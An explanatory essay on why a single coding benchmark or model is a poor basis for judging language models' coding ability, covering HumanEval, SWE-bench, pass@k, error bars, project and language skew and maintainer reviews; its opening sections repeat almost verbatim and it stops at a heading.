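# Why one benchmark or one model is not enough to judge how well language models code, and what testing on several shows

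## What a coding benchmark measures and what is claimed from it

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks with a rule for grading the answers. Researchers give the tasks to a large language model (a program trained on large amounts of text, including source code, to generate more), run the code it writes, and report the share of tasks on which the code worked. Companies publish these scores when they release a model, academics use them to show that a training method helps, and software teams use them to choose a tool.

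When *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark made from real bug reports, the best model solved 1.96% of the tasks. By early 2026, the best score on a cleaned-up subset had reached 80.9%, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Most people who read such a number want to know more broadly how well the model writes code, or how well language models write code in general. How much they can learn about that from a single benchmark or a single model depends first on what the tasks contain.

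### Two tasks taken apart

HumanEval is the older and simpler design. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced it alongside Codex, an early OpenAI model for code. One of its 164 tasks asks for a Python function that takes a list of whole numbers and adds up the odd ones in even positions. The model is given the function's opening line, a short description and a few examples, and writes the rest. For the list 5, 8, 7, 1 the answer is 12, because Python counts positions from zero, so 5 and 7 are in positions 0 and 2. The evaluator runs the function against several tests, 7.7 per task on average, and counts it as correct only if it passes them all. The 12-billion-parameter Codex passed this task in 17% of attempts. It passed an easier task, adding 1 to every number in a list, in 90% of attempts, and one about unscrambling a string in 0.5%.

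In a function-level task like this, the answer is one self-contained function or short program, and the prompt holds everything the model needs. Evaluators run the code instead of comparing its text with a human-written answer, because many different programs can do the same job. When Chen and colleagues scored Codex's answers by textual similarity to the human solution, the scores of correct and incorrect answers overlapped heavily.

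In SWE-bench, a model has to resolve an issue reported in an existing codebase. One task, django__django-11099, comes from Django, a Python framework for building websites. A user reported on Django's bug tracker that its two username validators accept a name that ends in a line break. Both validators use a pattern ending in `$`, which in Python also matches just before a final line break. The user suggested replacing the two ends of the pattern with `\A` and `\Z`. The model receives this report and the whole codebase as it stood before the fix. It has to find the right file, edit it and return a patch, which is a list of line-by-line changes.

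The human fix, called the reference solution or gold patch, replaced `$` with `\Z` on two lines of one file. The model is given neither this fix nor the tests used for grading, which are called hidden tests. Some of these tests fail on the old code and pass once the bug is fixed. Others pass both before and after the fix, and are there to detect patches that break something else. OpenAI says the model solves the task only if every test passes. A patch that followed the user's suggestion exactly should also pass, because it rejects the same usernames as the reference solution.

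Hardly any of the difficulty here lies in writing code. The user had already spelled out the fix, so the remaining work was to find two lines in a large project and change only those. Other SWE-bench tasks demand more, but a small change to a large codebase is typical. Jimenez and colleagues report that the average codebase has 438,000 lines and the average reference solution changes 33.

SWE-bench draws its tasks from about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) in 12 popular Python projects. It includes only accepted pull requests that resolved a reported issue, changed the project's tests, and made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks. A pass on SWE-bench therefore means that a model's code passed tests that developers wrote to accompany their own fix, not to judge someone else's.

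A model answers a HumanEval problem in a single reply. Issue resolution today usually involves a harness, the program that gives the model tools, runs its commands and manages its context. *SWE-bench Verified*, from the research group Epoch AI, describes one in detail. The model takes an action, such as running a command or editing a file, sees the output, and continues until it finishes or reaches a limit of two million tokens (word fragments), with a separate allowance for text it rereads. The model has no network access, and Epoch AI deletes the part of the project's history that contains the human fix. It also leaves out 16 of the benchmark's 500 tasks because they do not run reliably on its machines. These choices are sensible, but another evaluator could reasonably make different ones.

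### The benchmarks in common use

MBPP, LiveCodeBench and BigCodeBench are function-level benchmarks similar to HumanEval. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) introduced MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), a set of 974 short Python tasks written by crowdworkers. Each task has three tests, and the prompt includes them. LiveCodeBench (Jain, Han and colleagues, *LiveCodeBench*, 2024) collects programming contest problems and records their dates, so evaluators can test a model only on problems newer than its training data. BigCodeBench is closer to everyday programming, with 1,140 Python tasks that use 139 software libraries (*Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, 2026).

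SWE-bench Verified, the cleaned-up subset mentioned above, has 500 tasks that OpenAI selected in 2024 after software engineers reviewed 1,699 of the originals, three engineers to a task. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, after an audit found faulty tests and signs that models had seen the answers. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 1,865 longer tasks from 41 codebases, and 731 of the tasks are public. Its reference solutions average 107 lines across four files, and each task comes with a list of requirements and, where the tests depend on them, the names that new functions must have. Terminal-Bench covers command-line work, such as compiling programs, training models and configuring systems. Version 2.0 had 89 tasks, each with an instruction, an isolated computing environment, tests and a reference solution, according to *On Data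 Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026).

A study that names a benchmark may have used only some of its tasks. *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?* (Sharifloo, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 378 tasks from MBPP, the 175 newest from LiveCodeBench and the 148 hardest from BigCodeBench. Those selections are defensible, but a model's score on the 148 hardest BigCodeBench tasks does not show how it would score on all 1,140.

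Versions of the same benchmark can differ greatly, as Terminal-Bench shows. Version 2.1 fixed 28 of the 89 tasks, according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 83.1% on the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard and 33.8% on Terminal-Bench 3.0. For version 4.0, the maintainers fixed 19 tasks and removed eight others, two of them because all the latest models solved them every time.

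### From answers to a score

Language models choose their output partly at random, so the same model can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. The standard measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers passes the tests, and the usual headline score is pass@1. To estimate it, Chen and colleagues draw n answers to a task, count the c answers that pass, and compute

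pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k answers picked from the n are all failures. One minus that is the chance of at least one success, and the average over all tasks gives the score.

Suppose a model produces 10 answers and 3 pass. For k = 1, the formula gives 1 − 7/10 = 0.30. For k = 5, there are 252 ways to pick five answers, and 21 of them contain only failures, so the formula gives 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. Using the pass rate of 0.3 to compute 1 − 0.7⁵ gives about 0.83, but this method underestimates the score on average. The chance of k failures in a row, (1 − p)ᵏ, is a curve that bends upwards in p, so random errors in the estimate of p raise the failure term on average and lower the score.

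The choice of k changes what pass@k measures. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one answer per task and 70.2% with a hundred. The second figure counts a task as solved if any of the hundred answers is correct, which helps only a user who can find the correct one. A further-trained version of Codex solved 77.5% when the tests were used to choose among a hundred answers, and 44.5% when the chosen answer was the one to which the model had assigned the highest average probability. Evaluators often generate only one answer per task, as Sharifloo and colleagues did, and pass@1 is then the share of tasks passed.

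A score also carries an error from the limited number of tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger, imaginary pool of similar tasks. With a score of p on n tasks, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

For a model that scores 80% on 500 tasks, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or about 1.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 3.5 points, to either side of the score, so it runs from 76.5% to 83.5%. For the same score on HumanEval's 164 tasks, the interval would extend 6.1 points to either side.

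The formula assumes that the tasks are independent, but SWE-bench tasks probably are not, because they all come from twelve projects. Miller found that on a reading-comprehension benchmark, where many questions share a passage, the correct standard error was three times the simple one. I would not assume the same factor for code, but 1.8 points is more likely too small than too large.

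## What a coding benchmark measures and what is claimed from it

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks with a rule for grading the answers. Researchers give the tasks to a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text, including source code, to generate more text), run the code it writes, and report the share of tasks on which the code worked. Companies publish these scores when they release a model, academics use them to show that a training method helps, and software teams use them to choose a tool.

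When Jimenez, Yang and colleagues introduced a benchmark made from real bug reports and feature requests in *SWE-bench* (2023), the best model solved 1.96% of the tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the best score on a cleaned-up subset had reached 80.9% by early 2026. Most people who read such a score want to know something broader, such as how well the model writes code or how well language models do in general. How much they can learn about this from one benchmark or one model depends first on what the tasks contain.

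### Two tasks taken apart

HumanEval is the older and simpler design. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced it alongside Codex, an early OpenAI model for code. One of its 164 tasks gives the model the opening line of a Python function, a short description and a few examples. The function must take a list of whole numbers and add up the odd ones in even positions. For the list 5, 8, 7, 1 the answer is 12, because Python counts positions from zero, so 5 and 7 are in positions 0 and 2. The model writes the rest of the function, which counts as correct only if it passes every test for that task. HumanEval has an average of 7.7 tests per task. The 12-billion-parameter Codex passed this task in 17% of attempts, an easier one (adding 1 to every number in a list) in 90%, and one about unscrambling a string in 0.5%.

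In a function-level task like this one, the answer is one self-contained function or short program, and the prompt contains everything the model needs. Evaluators run the code instead of comparing its text with a human-written answer, because many different programs can do the same job. When Chen and colleagues scored Codex's answers by textual similarity to the human solution, the scores of correct and incorrect answers overlapped heavily.

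Issue resolution, the kind of task in SWE-bench, is quite different. In the task django__django-11099, a user of Django, a Python framework for building websites, reported on its bug tracker that its two username validators accept a name that ends in a line break. Both validators use a pattern ending in `$`, which in Python also matches just before a final line break. The user suggested starting the pattern with `\A` and ending it with `\Z` instead. The model receives this report and the whole codebase as it stood before the fix. It has to find the right file, edit it and return a patch, which is a list of line-by-line changes.

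The human fix, called the reference solution or gold patch, replaced `$` with `\Z` on two lines of one file. The model sees neither this fix nor the tests used to grade its patch, which are called hidden tests. Some hidden tests fail on the old code and pass once the bug is fixed. Others pass both before and after the fix, and catch patches that break something else. According to OpenAI, the model solves the task only if every test passes. A patch that followed the user's suggestion exactly should also pass, since it rejects the same usernames as the reference solution.

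Hardly any of the difficulty here lies in writing code. The user had already spelled out the fix, so the model only had to find two lines in a large project, change them, and leave the rest alone. Many SWE-bench tasks demand more, but small edits in large codebases are normal. Jimenez and colleagues report that the codebases average 438,000 lines and that the reference solutions change an average of 33.

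How SWE-bench's tasks were built also affects what a pass means. The benchmark draws on about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular Python projects. It includes only accepted ones that resolved a reported issue, changed the project's tests, and made at least one of those tests go from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks. A model is therefore graded by tests that developers wrote to accompany their own fixes, not to judge someone else's.

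A model answers a HumanEval problem in a single reply. Issue resolution today usually involves a harness, the program around a model that gives it tools, runs its commands and manages its context. *SWE-bench Verified*, by the research group Epoch AI, documents one in detail. The model takes an action, such as running a command or editing a file, sees the output, and continues until it finishes or uses up a budget of two million tokens (word fragments), with a separate allowance for text it rereads. The model has no network access, and Epoch AI deletes the part of the project's history that contains the human fix. It also leaves out 16 of the subset's 500 tasks because they do not run reliably on its machines. These choices are all sensible, but another evaluator could reasonably make different ones.

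### The benchmarks in common use

Three other function-level benchmarks closely resemble HumanEval. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) introduced MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), a set of 974 short Python tasks written by crowdworkers. Each task has three tests, which the prompt shows to the model. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) gathers problems from programming contests and records the date of each, so an evaluator can test a model only on problems newer than its training data. BigCodeBench is closer to everyday programming. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) describes it as a set of 1,140 Python tasks that draw on 139 software libraries.

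SWE-bench Verified is a cleaned-up subset of SWE-bench. OpenAI selected its 500 tasks in 2024, after three software engineers had reviewed each of 1,699 original tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting it in February 2026, after an audit found faulty tests and signs that models had seen the answers. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 longer tasks, 731 of them public, from 41 codebases. Its reference solutions average 107 lines across four files, and each task comes with a list of requirements and, where the tests depend on them, the names that new functions must have. Terminal-Bench covers work at the command line, such as compiling programs, training models and configuring systems. Version 2.0 had 89 tasks, each with an instruction, an isolated computing environment, tests and a reference solution, according to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026).

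A study that reports a benchmark score may have used only some of the benchmark's tasks. *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?* (Sharifloo, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 378 tasks from MBPP, 175 recent ones from LiveCodeBench and the 148 hardest from BigCodeBench. These selections are defensible, but a model's score on the 148 hardest BigCodeBench tasks is a poor guide to its score on all 1,140.

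A model's score on Terminal-Bench can differ widely between versions. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 83.1% on the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard and 33.8% on Terminal-Bench 3.0. The tasks also change between versions. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* reports that version 2.1 repaired 28 of the 89 tasks. For version 4.0, the maintainers fixed 19 tasks and removed eight others, two of them because the latest models solved them every time.

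### From answers to a score

Language models choose their output partly at random, so the same model can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. The standard measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers passes the tests, and the usual headline score is pass@1. To estimate it, Chen and colleagues draw n answers to a task, count the c answers that pass, and compute

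pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k answers picked from the n are all failures. One minus that is the chance of at least one success, and the average over all tasks gives the score.

Suppose a model produces 10 answers and 3 pass. For k = 1 the formula gives 1 − 7/10 = 0.30. For k = 5 there are 252 ways to pick five answers, of which 21 contain only failures, so the result is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. Computing 1 − 0.7⁵ from the pass rate of 0.3 gives 0.83, but this method is biased low. The chance of k failures in a row, (1 − p)ᵏ, is a convex function of p, so random errors in the estimate of p raise the estimated chance of failure on average, which lowers the score.

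The choice of k changes what pass@k measures. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one answer per task and 70.2% with a hundred. The second figure means that at least one of the hundred answers was correct, which helps only a user who can find it. A further-trained version of Codex scored 77.5% when the tests were used to select the correct answer from a hundred, and 44.5% when the answer to which the model had assigned the highest average probability was selected instead. Evaluators often make only one attempt per task, as Sharifloo and colleagues did, and pass@1 is then the share of tasks passed.

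A score also carries an error from the limited number of tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger, imaginary pool of similar tasks. With a score of p on n tasks, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

If a model scores 80% on 500 tasks, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or about 1.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 3.5 points, to either side, from 76.5% to 83.5%. On HumanEval's 164 tasks, the interval for the same score would extend 6.1 points to either side.

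The formula assumes that the tasks are independent, but SWE-bench tasks probably are not, because they all come from twelve projects. Miller found that on a reading-comprehension benchmark, where many questions share a passage, the correct standard error was three times the simple one. The factor may differ for code, but 1.8 points is more likely too small than too large.

The difference between two models' scores includes the sampling error of both. If each scores around 80% on 500 tasks, a gap of less than about 5 points could be due to chance. Comparing the results task by task lowers this threshold, because models tend to fail the same tasks and much of the noise cancels. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' results, the threshold falls to about 3.5 points. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmark papers and found that only 16% used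 uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

### From a score to a claim

Error bars account for the chance involved in drawing tasks from a pool of similar ones, but not for whether that pool resembles the work people care about. Psychologists use the term construct validity for how well a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Bean and colleagues apply this idea to language models by splitting a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task that stands in for it, a metric, and a claim about the phenomenon. For SWE-bench, the phenomenon might be skill at software engineering, the task is resolving issues in twelve Python projects, and the metric is the share of issues on which every hidden test passes. A model could score well and still lack much of that skill, such as the ability to work out what to build. Only 53% of the papers they reviewed offered any evidence that their benchmark was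 valid in this sense, and fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

Evidence that a benchmark is valid can come from other benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two kinds of such evidence. Convergent validity means that scores from several tests of the same ability should broadly agree. Discriminant validity means that those scores should agree with each other more than with scores from tests of something else. A single benchmark cannot show either, however many tasks it has.

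In practice, claims go well beyond what such checks have established. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (Shibaev, Kudrevskaia et al., 2026), a position paper led by researchers at the software company JetBrains, traces one case. In July 2025 the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3-Coder. The announcement gave results on eight coding benchmarks, five of which tested issue resolution in the style of SWE-bench. It claimed "exceptional performance in both coding and agentic tasks" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Qwen3-Coder*), where "agentic" means that the model acts through tools over many steps. An unconnected blog then reported that Chinese models were "winning", citing Qwen3-Coder's score of 67% on SWE-bench against 54.6% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

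If both models took the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the 12.4-point gap is about four standard errors, too large to put down to chance. But the blog presented a lead over one rival on Python bug reports as a lead over all models in coding. Qwen claimed less in its own model card, describing the model as strong among open models and "comparable to Claude Sonnet", an Anthropic model that the blog's sentence left out.

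Shibaev and colleagues find each step understandable in isolation, and call the distance between the measured score and the final claim the "meaning gap". They note that a higher score on SWE-bench Verified could reflect engineering skill that carries over to other work, skill confined to issue resolution, adaptation to the benchmark's format or harness, contamination (exposure in training to the tasks or their solutions), or a mixture. Readers can't tell which from the score alone. Shibaev and colleagues accept that when two models are far apart in overall competence, a large and consistent gap on one benchmark is often a fair shorthand for a difference in ability. They are concerned about models that score close together and models whose makers trained them for the benchmark, and they support this concern with experiments on the second group.

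### What has to carry over

A general claim about coding can rest on three different inferences, and any of them can fail while the other two hold.

One inference people draw from a model's benchmark score is how well it will do on other tasks. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* includes two small open models that scored 70.1% and 71.3% on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests. Anyone choosing between them by those scores would have seen little difference, but on BigCodeBench they scored 20.6% and 8.2%.

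Another inference extends a result from one model to other models. People make it when they try a prompt or a training method on one model and recommend it for all models, or when they call a task hard because one model failed it. In one set-up that Jimenez and colleagues tested, Anthropic's Claude 2 resolved 110 issues and their own model, SWE-Llama 13b, resolved 91. The totals are fairly close, but Claude 2 resolved only 42% of the issues that SWE-Llama resolved.

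People may also take a score from one set-up to hold in others, where a set-up includes the harness, the prompt and the limits on time and tokens. When Epoch AI rebuilt its harness and computing environment and changed its token limits in February 2026, scores on SWE-bench Verified rose significantly. The Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard lists GPT-5.5 at 83.4% with OpenAI's own harness and 78.2% with Terminus 2, a neutral one. Claude Fable 5 scored 83.1% with Anthropic's harness and 80.4% with Terminus 2. GPT-5.5 therefore leads by 0.3 points when each model uses its maker's harness, while Fable 5 leads by 2.2 points when both use Terminus 2. Both gaps are within the margins of error and smaller than the 5.2 points that GPT-5.5 lost by changing harness.

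## Which languages, projects and kinds of work a benchmark covers

How well a benchmark score predicts performance on other tasks depends on how closely those tasks resemble the ones in the benchmark. People who build benchmarks choose tasks they can find in public, run on their own machines and grade without a human, so the tasks are not a random sample of all programming work.

Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026) give unusually full figures for this selection in *SWE-rebench V2*. Their software builds tasks like those in SWE-bench from the history of public projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site. They started with about 580,000 candidates from 21,000 projects, each a merged code change that resolved a reported issue and came with tests, and kept 32,079 tasks from 3,617 projects, or about one candidate in eighteen. They dropped a candidate if the software could not install the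 project, if no test went from failing to passing, if results changed between reruns, or if any of three language models flagged the issue as too vague to act on. These filters make the grades more trustworthy, but they also remove codebases that are hard to set up, systems that behave erratically, and requests that a programmer would have to ask about before starting.

### How much one project can weigh

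Shibaev and colleagues point out that 46% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from Django, the web framework with the username bug. That leaves about 270 tasks for the other eleven projects, an average of 25 each. A model's total is therefore

total = 0.46 × (score on Django) + 0.54 × (score on the rest)

Because Django accounts for 46% of the tasks, a model that scores 10 points higher on Django gains 4.6 points in total, even if it does no better on the other projects. Suppose model A solves 90% of the Django tasks and 70% of the tasks from each other project, while model B solves 75% everywhere. A's total is 0.46 × 90 + 0.54 × 70, or 79.2%, and B's is 75%. A leads by 4.2 points, although B is the better choice for work on any of the other eleven projects. If all twelve projects counted equally, A would average 71.7%, below B's 75%.

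Error bars don't reveal this problem. A lead of 4.2 points on 500 tasks can pass a paired significance test, and it would probably recur on a fresh sample with the same share of Django. Separate scores for each project would reveal it, but they are noisy, since a score of 80% on 25 tasks has a standard error of 8 points. Models A and B are invented, and few real models are likely to be so lopsided unless their makers trained them heavily on Django.

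Other collections have the same skew. In languages with many public projects, such as Python, Java and Go, Badertdinov and colleagues found that about 20% of the projects supplied roughly 80% of the tasks. *Longtail-SWE* (2026) spreads its tasks more evenly, drawing 202 issue-resolution tasks from 129 projects, so no single project can have much effect on the results.

### Programming languages

Python also dominates benchmarks other than SWE-bench. *CodeGolf Bench* (Padwal, 2025) lists eleven earlier code-generation benchmarks, and only three of them use any language besides Python. The list is one researcher's selection, not a systematic survey, but it includes HumanEval and MBPP. Some newer benchmarks cover a moderately wider range of languages. According to *Open-SWE-Traces* (2026), the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro are in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript.

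A benchmark may also offer far more languages than anyone tests. Padwal's benchmark has 115 problems in each of 60 languages, all asking for the shortest possible program, but Padwal ran nine models in only two of the languages, Python and C++. The results differed even between those two languages. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick wrote a correct program in 38.7% of Python attempts and 20% of C++ attempts, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 34.2% and 43.2%. Someone choosing between these two models by their Python scores would have picked Maverick, which succeeded less than half as often as Gemini in C++.

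In *Beyond Pass Rate*, Arefin (2026) tested nine small open models on 2,707 problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site, in 12 languages. LeetCode's own judge graded the answers. Yi-Coder 9B had the highest average correctness at 23.6%, followed by Qwen2.5-Coder 14B at 22.2% and Google's Gemma 2 27B at 18.9%. But the best model varied by language. Yi-Coder led in several of the most common languages, Qwen was especially strong in C#, JavaScript, Ruby, Swift and TypeScript, and Gemma did best in Go and Scala.

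Qwen solved 77.1% of the problems in at least one language, despite its low average across languages. Part of that difference comes from having up to twelve tries at each problem, as with pass@k. But 63% of all failures in the study were compile errors, which stop a program before it can run, so the models often failed on the rules of a language before their method of solving the problem could be tested.

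*PROBE* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) found a similar pattern with six models and five languages. Scores were generally higher in Python, C++ and Java than in C and Rust. The smaller open models had particular trouble with Rust, which is less common in training data.

The gaps between languages in issue resolution once looked very large. *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025) tested models on eight languages and reports that OpenAI's o1 resolved 48.2% of the Python issues, 21.1% of the Java issues, and less than 8% in each of the other six languages. Two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, V3 and R1, were almost level in Python, at 41.0% and 42.2%, but scored 7.0% and 22.7% in Java.

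These figures probably overstate the effect of language. Badertdinov and colleagues describe *Multi-SWE-bench* as covering seven languages, so the Python tasks seem to come from elsewhere. The source is most likely SWE-bench Verified, because every Python score is a multiple of 0.2, as it would be on 500 tasks. The gap between languages also depended on the harness. With MagentLess, o1 scored 27 points higher in Python than in Java. With MSWE-agent, its Python score fell to 28.8% while its Java score hardly moved, and the gap shrank to 7 points.

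Models have also improved a great deal since then. *SWE-Trail* (2026) reports scores on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of 300 issues in languages other than Python. The table gives the results for the highest-scoring of the three systems the paper compares. The margins come from the standard-error formula for a score and are somewhat too wide because each score averages three runs.

| Language | Tasks | Resolved | 95% margin, in points |
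|---|---|---|---|
| Rust | 43 | 75.2% | ±13 |
| Java | 43 | 72.9% | ±13 |
| PHP | 43 | 72.1% | ±13 |
| JavaScript | 31 | 71.0% | ±16 |
| C++ | 12 | 69.4% | ±26 |
| C | 30 | 68.9% | ±17 |
| Ruby | 44 | 64.4% | ±14 |
| TypeScript | 12 | 61.1% | ±28 |
| Go | 42 | 37.3% | ±15 |

The system scores clearly lower on Go than on most of the other languages, and the remaining differences could all be chance. With 42 tasks, it is hard to tell whether the system is weak at Go or the Go issues in this set happen to be difficult. Either way, its overall score of 65.7% would be a poor predictor of how well it works for a team that writes Go.

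Even uncommon languages are no longer an obvious weakness for the strongest models. *Longtail-SWE* covers 13 underrepresented languages, and the best of nine configurations solved 81.5% of its tasks at pass@1. This score is little help in predicting how the same configuration would do in Python, since the tasks are different, but it rules out the sort of collapse outside Python seen with o1 in 2025. The evidence of large gaps between languages now comes mainly from smaller and older models.

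Most benchmarks are also built around English. For *Terminal-Bench-LILT* (Kim, Uhlig and colleagues, 2026), native speakers wrote 300 coding tasks in ten human languages, including Arabic, Hindi, Japanese and Czech. The tasks involve things like text encoding and cultural conventions, and have no direct English equivalent. The best of six leading models passed 63.1%, and the models ranked differently than on general coding benchmarks.

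### Kinds of work

Every SWE-bench task needs a test that fails before the fix and passes after it, so the benchmark excludes some kinds of programming work. Reorganising code to make it easier to change, without altering its behaviour, normally makes no failing test pass. Reviewing a colleague's change or choosing between two designs produces no code to test.

SWE-bench also gives the model a fresh codebase for every task, so a model never has to deal with the consequences of its own earlier decisions. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) introduces 69 tasks in which an agent (a model running in a harness) receives a series of requests, each meant to take hours, and has to build on the code it wrote for the previous ones. The requests follow real progressions, such as successive versions of a programming language or a communication protocol. A clumsy design at the start can then cause failures several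 steps later. How often this happens is still unclear, because later steps may also simply be harder. The paper proposes separating the two effects by starting the agent at each step from the reference solution to the earlier ones, but leaves this comparison for future work.

Terminal-Bench tests command-line work, which separates models that score similarly on issue resolution. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) collects published scores for five models from early 2026 and before. The models score between 73.3% and 79.6% on SWE-bench Verified, and between 41.8% and 75.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The scores come from different publishers and harnesses, which could explain some of the spread on Terminal-Bench but hardly all 33 points.

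*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates how well OpenAI's agents did on work given to them by its own researchers from 1 August to 18 October 2026. *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that agents succeeded without human help on an estimated 79% of assignments to monitor training runs for problems, but only 25% of assignments to write code for inference and serving (running a trained model and delivering its answers to users).

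Neither job looks much like fixing a bug in Django. The 54-point gap between them does not isolate the effect of the kind of work, because the researchers chose which assignments to give the agents, and the assignments may also have differed in length. But if gaps of even half this size are common, an average over several kinds of work depends heavily on the mix. These agents would score 36% on a benchmark with four serving assignments for every monitoring assignment, and 68% if that ratio were reversed.

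The same difficulty affects comparisons over time. OpenAI estimates that success on assignments that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that the mix of tasks changed over those months, so part of the rise may come from better choices about which tasks to delegate. A fixed benchmark avoids this problem because every model gets the same tasks.

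### Code that passes and code that maintainers want

Epoch AI calls the set-up of SWE-bench Verified realistic because a model receives what a project's maintainer would see. Maintainers decide which changes enter a project, and they look at more than test results. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers to review patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks (*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, 2026).

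The four maintainers work on scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the benchmark's twelve projects. They reviewed 296 patches by five models, covering 95 of the 500 tasks. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. METR included the other 31, which had failed, to check whether the tests were rejecting good work. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had accepted at the time. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written a patch, and asked them to overlook missing tests because nobody had prompted the models to write any.

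The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes. Because such decisions are noisy, METR treated this as the best score anyone could expect and divided each model's acceptance rate by it, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted scores 50%. The maintainers' scores were on average 34.9 points lower than the test scores before this adjustment, and still 24.2 points lower after it, with a standard error of 2.7. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

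The adjustment rests on only 47 human fixes, so the 68% has a standard error of about 7 points, which METR leaves out of its margins. If the true figure were 54%, two standard errors lower, the gap would still be more than 15 points, by a rough calculation from the unadjusted results. There is therefore little doubt that a gap exists, though its size is uncertain.

Some of the objections concerned style or a project's conventions. In more serious cases the patch broke other code, or did not fix the reported problem even though it passed every test. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on 60 of the 95 tasks and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63, but METR found from the objections that the newer model had improved mainly in code quality, which the pass rate does not measure.

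METR's result undermines the reading of a 60% score as the share of real issues that a model can resolve for a maintainer. METR does not conclude that the models are incapable of writing acceptable patches. They had one attempt each, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review, and METR thinks better prompting could resolve many of the complaints. The newest model in the study is also more than a year old.

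Having maintainers review code takes a lot of their time, so some researchers use automatic measures of quality instead. Arefin ran linters, which are programs that flag untidy or suspicious code, on the LeetCode answers. Yi-Coder's code passed the linters 85.7% of the time and Qwen's 49.3%, although the two models were almost equally correct. Stable-Code 3B ranked first on a separate score for simple, regular structure but averaged only 0.7% on correctness. These measures capture something other than correctness, but maintainers may not care about it. About a quarter of the linter warnings were for print statements, which are easy to delete.

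### Narrow benchmarks for narrow claims

A benchmark has to cover only the kinds of coding someone wants to make claims about, which is a good reply to much of this criticism. Shibaev and colleagues criticize how people use SWE-bench Verified, but they say that its skew towards Django does not diminish its value as a benchmark, and that reporting a limited number of benchmarks is practical and reasonable. Nogueira and colleagues ask readers to interpret their results within the languages and problems they tested. Broader coverage also has a drawback, because with a fixed number of tasks, every added language or project leaves fewer for the rest. SWE-bench Multilingual, for example, has 12 tasks in C++.

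Django's 46% share of the tasks helps somebody who develops Django, because more tasks make the Django score more precise. With about 230 Django tasks, a score of 80% has a standard error of 2.6 points. If the 500 tasks were spread evenly over the twelve projects, Django would have about 42, and the standard error would be 6.2 points.

The Django score estimates only how often a model, in a particular harness, produces a patch that passes the developers' tests for a past issue in Django itself. It doesn't measure how well the model would work on a website built with Django, though it is easy to read it that way. Programmers at a company that runs such a website mostly change the website's code, which no task in the benchmark contains, and seldom touch the framework.

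## How the spread of difficulty decides which models can be told apart

Even tasks of exactly the right kind may fail to show which of two models is better. When both models pass a task, or both fail it, their totals move together and the gap between them stays the same. Only the tasks on which their results differ affect the gap:

score of A − score of B = (tasks only A passes − tasks only B passes) / all tasks

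If two models get different results on 20 tasks out of 500, the other 480 have no bearing on which one comes out ahead.

### Counting the tasks that separate models

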